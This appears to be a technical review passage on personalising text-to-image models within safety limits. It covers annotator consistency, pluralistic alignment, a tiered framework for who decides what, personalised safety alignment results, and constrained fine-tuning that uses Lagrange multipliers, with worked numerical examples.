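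Image preference datasets rarely include such repeats, but they contain other evidence of whether people choose at random. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared generated posters, logos and other designs. Each designer compared four images for a prompt in all six possible pairs, and the choices always formed a consistent order, which coin flips would do only 37.5% of the time. Designers agreed with each other about as much as people agree about food or films, and more on typography than on colour harmony. The consistent orders rule out purely random choices, but the same designers might still choose differently a week later.

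Knowing who made each choice helps too. Bai and colleagues predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices better with personal weights than with shared ones. Some of the disagreement in that dataset, which Adaptive-DPO also uses, is therefore predictable from a person's other choices, whereas random errors would not be. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which predicts a range of scores for each item rather than one, can detect disagreement without data on who made each choice. But it can't identify the cause, because careless answers and conflicting tastes both widen the range.

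Repeated choices also have limits, because someone who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake twice. Asking people for their reasons is a useful check. *DesignPref* (2025) collected 12,000 comparisons from 20 professional designers, whose agreement was low (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The designers explained their choices for pairs that strongly divided them, and their explanations showed that they wanted different things, such as dark or bright colours and simple or detailed screens.

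Tastes can also change between the two sessions. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a representative of a disability community rated generated images of its members, then rated them again six months later. The two sets agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54, partly because the rater's standards had shifted. A gap of days or weeks would make such a shift less likely and still give people time to forget their first answers.

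Developers could repeat a few hundred pairs at little cost. With 400 repeats, the standard error on how often people agree with themselves would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Developers could then screen annotators for consistency rather than agreement with others. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a study of twins, excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. A person with rare but stable tastes would pass that test, but HPSv3's screening would probably exclude them.

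## What should happen when a user's preference conflicts with a shared standard?

Pooling users' preferences can override tastes that harm nobody. But a user may also want a picture that other people have reason to limit. The user should have more or less say depending on whom the picture affects.

If someone likes blurry, badly lit photographs, nobody else gains from correcting that taste. A user who never wants to see blood or needles is asking for stricter limits than the default, which don't harm other users if they apply to that user alone. A realistic fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe is different because it can harm the politician and the people it deceives, none of whom asked for it.

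A detailed picture of a wound may be ordinary work for a medical illustrator, distressing for someone who has been in an accident, and a threat if someone sends it to a former partner. The generator often can't distinguish these cases because the prompt could be the same in each.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways a model can serve people who disagree. They write mainly about language models but expect the definitions to apply to images too. Suppose that, for the prompt "a beautiful house", 70% of people would choose a modern house and 30% a traditional one:

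- A steerable model draws whichever kind the user has asked for.
- A distributional model draws a modern house 70% of the time, matching the population.
- An Overton-pluralistic model offers every reasonable answer, for instance as a set of pictures that includes both kinds. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable.

Preference sliders and user embeddings are meant to provide steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also puts personalisation in this category. Steering suits tastes and sensitivities because one person's setting doesn't change anyone else's pictures.

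None of the three definitions settles what to do about harm to others. If 2% of people wanted the fake bribery photograph, a distributional model would produce it 2% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting such a model to reasonable answers, but then someone has to decide what is reasonable, just as someone has to decide which attributes users may steer in a steerable model.

### Personalisation within bounds

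Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose dividing these decisions between three tiers. Their framework is for language models, but it carries over easily:

1. The model's provider blocks whatever the law forbids. For images, this would include sexual images of children.
2. The provider, or a company that builds an application on the model, adds its own rules. An app for children might ban gore, while one for medical illustrators allows it.
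3. The user decides everything else.

No tier can override the one above it. Users can choose any style and make the limits stricter for themselves, but they can't remove a limit that protects other people. The rules can also require things, such as a visible label on every photorealistic picture of a real person.

One objection to Kirk and colleagues' framework is that it specifies who decides but not which principles should guide providers beyond existing law. Another is that a provider's poor decision affects every app built on its model. If the provider of a popular model removes all nudity, for example, life-drawing apps that use the model lose it too.

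A shared standard is also hard to enforce, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion and run it without the safety adapter that a provider has added. Providers themselves differ in what they want to allow. Kirk and colleagues note, for example, that the far-right platform Gab had already advertised its own text-to-image model.

A deeper objection is that no default is neutral, so a "shared standard" may just be somebody else's preference. Kirk and colleagues themselves argue that ordinary preference training already personalises a model to its annotators. They cite a language-model project in which five contractors supplied half the data. Image rewards such as HPS v2 rely on a similarly narrow group of annotators. Sorensen and colleagues likewise accept that pluralism "may never be completely neutral".

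This objection is stronger against bounds than against defaults, because users can override a default but not a bound. Whoever sets a bound should therefore give them a better reason for it than the average annotator's taste.

One way to make that reasoning explicit is to appoint a jury, estimate how much each member values each possible picture, and combine the values with a stated rule. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such rules. For $n$ jurors with values $u_j$, the combined value is

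$$W_k = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{j} u_j^{\,1-k}\Big)^{1/(1-k)}$$

With $k = 0$ this is the average. As $k$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest single value. Suppose nine jurors value a realistic fake at 1.0 and the tenth, the person it shows, values it at 0.1. All ten value an obvious cartoon of the same scene at 0.8. The fake scores higher on the average (0.91 to 0.80), but the cartoon scores slightly higher on the geometric mean (0.80 to 0.79) and much higher on the lowest value (0.80 to 0.10). Choosing $k$ is itself a moral judgment, though critics can at least see which judgment the developers made. The calculation also assumes that different people's ratings are comparable.

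### Personalising the safety limits themselves

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to give each user separate limits. They divided sensitive content into ten categories. Three (illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political misinformation) stay off limits for everyone. The limits on the other seven, which include violence, sexuality, self-harm and hate, depend on the user.

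The training data consists of 44,100 preference pairs from 1,000 simulated users. Each user has a randomly sampled age, gender, religion and health, from which GPT-4.1-mini inferred the categories that person would ban. For each sensitive concept, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe version of the same scene, and FLUX.1-dev generated an image from each. When the prompt is unsafe, the safe image is the preferred one if the user bans the category, and the unsafe image is preferred if the user allows it. When the prompt is safe, the safe image is always preferred.

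In PSA, a language model turns each profile into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector enters the generator through an extra cross-attention term, much as in PPD, and training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss. PSA makes generation about 6% slower.

The table compares PSA with two methods that apply the same limits to everyone. The flagged columns give the share of images from sensitive prompts that two automatic classifiers marked as inappropriate.

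| Model | Flagged, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flagged, Stable Diffusion XL | HPS v2.1, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 58.0% | 0.284 |
| SLD | 31.1% | – | – |
| SafetyDPO | 43.0% | 46.5% | 0.261 |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 25.6% | 39.0% | 0.302 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 20.3% | 9.6% | 0.287 |

With the strictest profile on Stable Diffusion XL, PSA protects far better than SafetyDPO. It adapts less convincingly to the permissive user, who bans only non-consensual content. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the flagged share of that user's images still falls by half, which is 82% of the strictest user's reduction, so PSA acts mostly as a uniform filter on that model. The profile matters much more on Stable Diffusion XL, where the permissive user gets 39% of the strictest user's reduction.

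Lei and colleagues attribute the permissive profile's high HPS score to relaxing over-cautious limits. That can't explain why it beats the original model, which had no such limits. Training on images from the stronger FLUX.1-dev may have helped, although SafetyDPO's score fell after training on the same data.

PSA also outperformed prompt rewriting, in which GPT-4 edits each prompt to suit the user's profile before the generator receives it. An image passed if it contained nothing the user bans and still showed any allowed content that the prompt requested. On Stable Diffusion XL, 68.4% of PSA's images passed, compared with 57.2% for the best rewriting method, which combined rewriting with SafetyDPO. For users not in the training data, the figures were 65.2% and 54.4%. Rewriting tended to remove sensitive content even for users who allowed it.

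### Guessing sensitivities from demographics

These users and their sensitivities are all invented. The most permissive test profile is a 35-year-old man with a hearing impairment. A 60-year-old Christian woman with depression bans self-harm and sexuality, and a 19-year-old Buddhist man with a visual impairment bans hate, propaganda and violence. A real person with the same traits might want none of these limits. Kirk and colleagues list such profiling among the main risks of personalisation because it sorts people into categories without their consent.

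Three experts reviewed a sample of the training data and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83), but they checked only whether the unsafe images showed the intended content and whether the rewritten prompts removed it. Nobody asked real people with these traits what they wanted to see.

The demographic details may not be necessary. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version that received only the demographic profile passed 38.4% of the time, one that received only the lists of banned and allowed categories passed 51.2%, and the full version passed 64.3%. That last gain is puzzling, because the lists alone determine which image wins each training pair. One possible explanation is that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which had also inferred the users' preferences, had access to the whole profile and favored images that fit its assumptions about people with that profile.

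Lei and colleagues recommend that real products let users set their limits explicitly rather than infer them. They also recommend a universal safety floor that no profile can lower, but where that floor should lie is harder to say. Their adjustable categories include harassment, with test concepts such as exposing someone's personal ID, and sexuality, which includes upskirt photography. Both examples can harm the person in the picture, so they shouldn't be treated as matters of the user's own sensitivity.

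### Why a preference weight is not a limit

The simplest way to include safety in a multi-reward model is to add a safety reward $r_{\text{safe}}$ with its own preference weight. But a user who controls that weight can set it to zero, and other rewards can outweigh safety even when the weight is above zero. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) points out that when the training prompts include unsafe requests, rewarding fidelity to the prompt pushes the model towards unsafe images. In Lu and colleagues' test of five preferences, adding up parameter changes also lowered safety, even though safety was one of the five.

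A constraint instead sets a level that the safety reward must reach. Let $r_w$ be the weighted sum of the user's other rewards. The problem becomes

$$\max_p\;\; \mathbb{E}_p[r_w] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}_p[r_{\text{safe}}] \ge b$$

The standard way to solve it is to add $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_p[r_{\text{safe}}] - b)$ to the objective, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the same form for language models. For a given $\lambda$, the best model is

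$$p_\lambda(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_w(x) + \lambda\, r_{\text{safe}}(x)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a weight on safety, but it is set by the required safety level rather than by the user. Raising $\lambda$ never lowers the average safety reward, so there is a smallest value $\lambda^*$ that reaches the required level, provided some model can exceed that level. If the user's own weight on safety is $s$, the total weight becomes the larger of $s$ and $\lambda^*$. Users can therefore make the model safer than required but not less safe.

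### A worked example

Suppose a prompt about a politician can produce only two images, equally likely under the reference model. One could pass for a news photograph and has a safety reward of 0. The other is an obvious cartoon and has a safety reward of 1. Let $\alpha = 0.2$, and require an average safety reward of at least 0.9, so the model must produce the cartoon at least 90% of the time.

A user whose rewards favour the fake photograph by one point would get the cartoon only 0.7% of the time without a safety term. To reach 90%, the odds must be 9 to 1 in favour of the cartoon, so $(\lambda - 1)/0.2 = \ln 9$, and $\lambda^* = 1.44$. The table shows what happens with other users:

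| User's preference for the fake | Cartoons with no safety weight | Cartoons with a fixed safety weight of 1.44 | Multiplier that the constraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | under 0.01% | 6% | 2.44 |
| 1 point | 0.7% | 90% | 1.44 |
| None | 50% | 99.9% | 0.44 |
| −1 point (prefers the cartoon) | 99.3% | over 99.99% | 0 |

The multiplier has to change with the user's other settings, as the third column shows. If the safety slider had a fixed minimum instead, a minimum that suits one user would give almost no protection against someone with a stronger preference for the fake, and it would be needlessly strict for the user who doesn't care.

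Developers don't need to know $\lambda^*$ in advance. They can repeatedly train the model, measure its average safety reward and adjust the multiplier:

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{safe}}])\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose we start from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 1$ and train the model fully at each update. For the one-point user, the share of cartoons then rises from 0.7% to 37% after the first update and to 89% after the second.

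### Constrained fine-tuning of diffusion models

In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They set a minimum level for every reward and looked for the model that meets all the minimums while staying as close as possible to the reference model. Training alternated between backpropagating through the rewards and updating the multipliers.

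One experiment combined MPS, a human-preference reward, with penalties for oversaturated colours and harsh local contrast. With equal weights, the model satisfied the penalties but its MPS score fell. With constraints, it came close to the required improvement on all three. Another experiment used several aesthetic and preference rewards. With equal weights, the model overfit one reward and neglected HPS, while constraints raised all the rewards to about the required level. The constrained model also stayed closer to the reference model.

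Equal weights are an easy baseline to beat. The ideal constrained model is always the best model for some weighted sum, so a long enough search over weights could find it too. Constraints make that search unnecessary, and a threshold such as "half a standard deviation better" is easier to interpret than a weight. The experiments also didn't include a safety reward or test what happens when a user changes the settings after training.

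For an adjustable model, the multiplier must be right at every balance a user can choose. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) offer one possible approach in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*. Their network takes the multiplier as an input, and the sampler adjusts the multiplier during denoising according to how well a batch of previews meets the constraints. If the required level changes, the sampler can adapt without the network being retrained. They tested this on wireless networks, investment portfolios and a simple artificial distribution, but not on images.

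Researchers have also used a multiplier to protect people other than the user. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) trains a controller for a text-to-image model to increase a reward for matching the prompt, subject to a constraint against reproducing memorised training images.

### An average does not bind every image

Even when the constraint in the example holds exactly, one picture in ten is the fake photograph. A user who generates ten pictures has a 65% chance of getting at least one fake. Raising the required level to 99.9% takes a multiplier of only 2.38, but a service that produces a million such pictures a day would still produce about a thousand fakes.

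The violations can also be concentrated in one group of prompts. If a tenth of the prompts concern real people, a model could be unsafe on all of those and still reach an average of 90% by being safe on the rest. Separate constraints for different groups of prompts, each with its own multiplier, would prevent this. The same applies to users, since an average over everyone allows one person to receive all the fakes.

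Constraining the average is right for some problems. Hadou and colleagues give the example of wireless users whose signals interfere. No single setting gives everyone a good connection, but alternating between settings can do so on average. An average is the wrong constraint for images of a politician, because one convincing fake harms the politician even if nine other images are harmless cartoons.

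If a shared standard must hold for every image, the model must give forbidden images zero probability. In the earlier formula for ideal fine-tuning, this means a reward of zero for allowed images and minus infinity for forbidden ones. Fine-tuning then adds $\nabla \log h(x_t, t)$ to the score, where $h$ is the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ will turn into an allowed one. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) trains a small network to estimate $h$ from images labelled as allowed or forbidden, and uses the resulting gradient to steer the sampler.

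The method would never produce a forbidden image if its estimate of $h$ were perfect and sampling were exact, but a learned estimate makes mistakes. When there are two constraints, the method also uses weights again, because it multiplies each constraint's gradient by a coefficient and adds the results. Setting a coefficient to zero removes that constraint, so a provider would have to prevent users from changing the coefficients.

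A provider can also check each finished image and discard the ones that fail. If a model produces 10% fakes and the checker catches 95% of them without rejecting any cartoons, about one delivered picture in 180 is still a fake. Real checkers may do worse on unfamiliar content. Lei and colleagues compared the two classifiers from their main test with human judgments. On ordinary unsafe images, the classifiers had an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means no errors. On harder categories such as propaganda, their score fell to 0.61, while a vision-language model scored 0.89. If a constraint uses these classifiers as its safety reward, a model can meet the required level and still produce the propaganda they miss.
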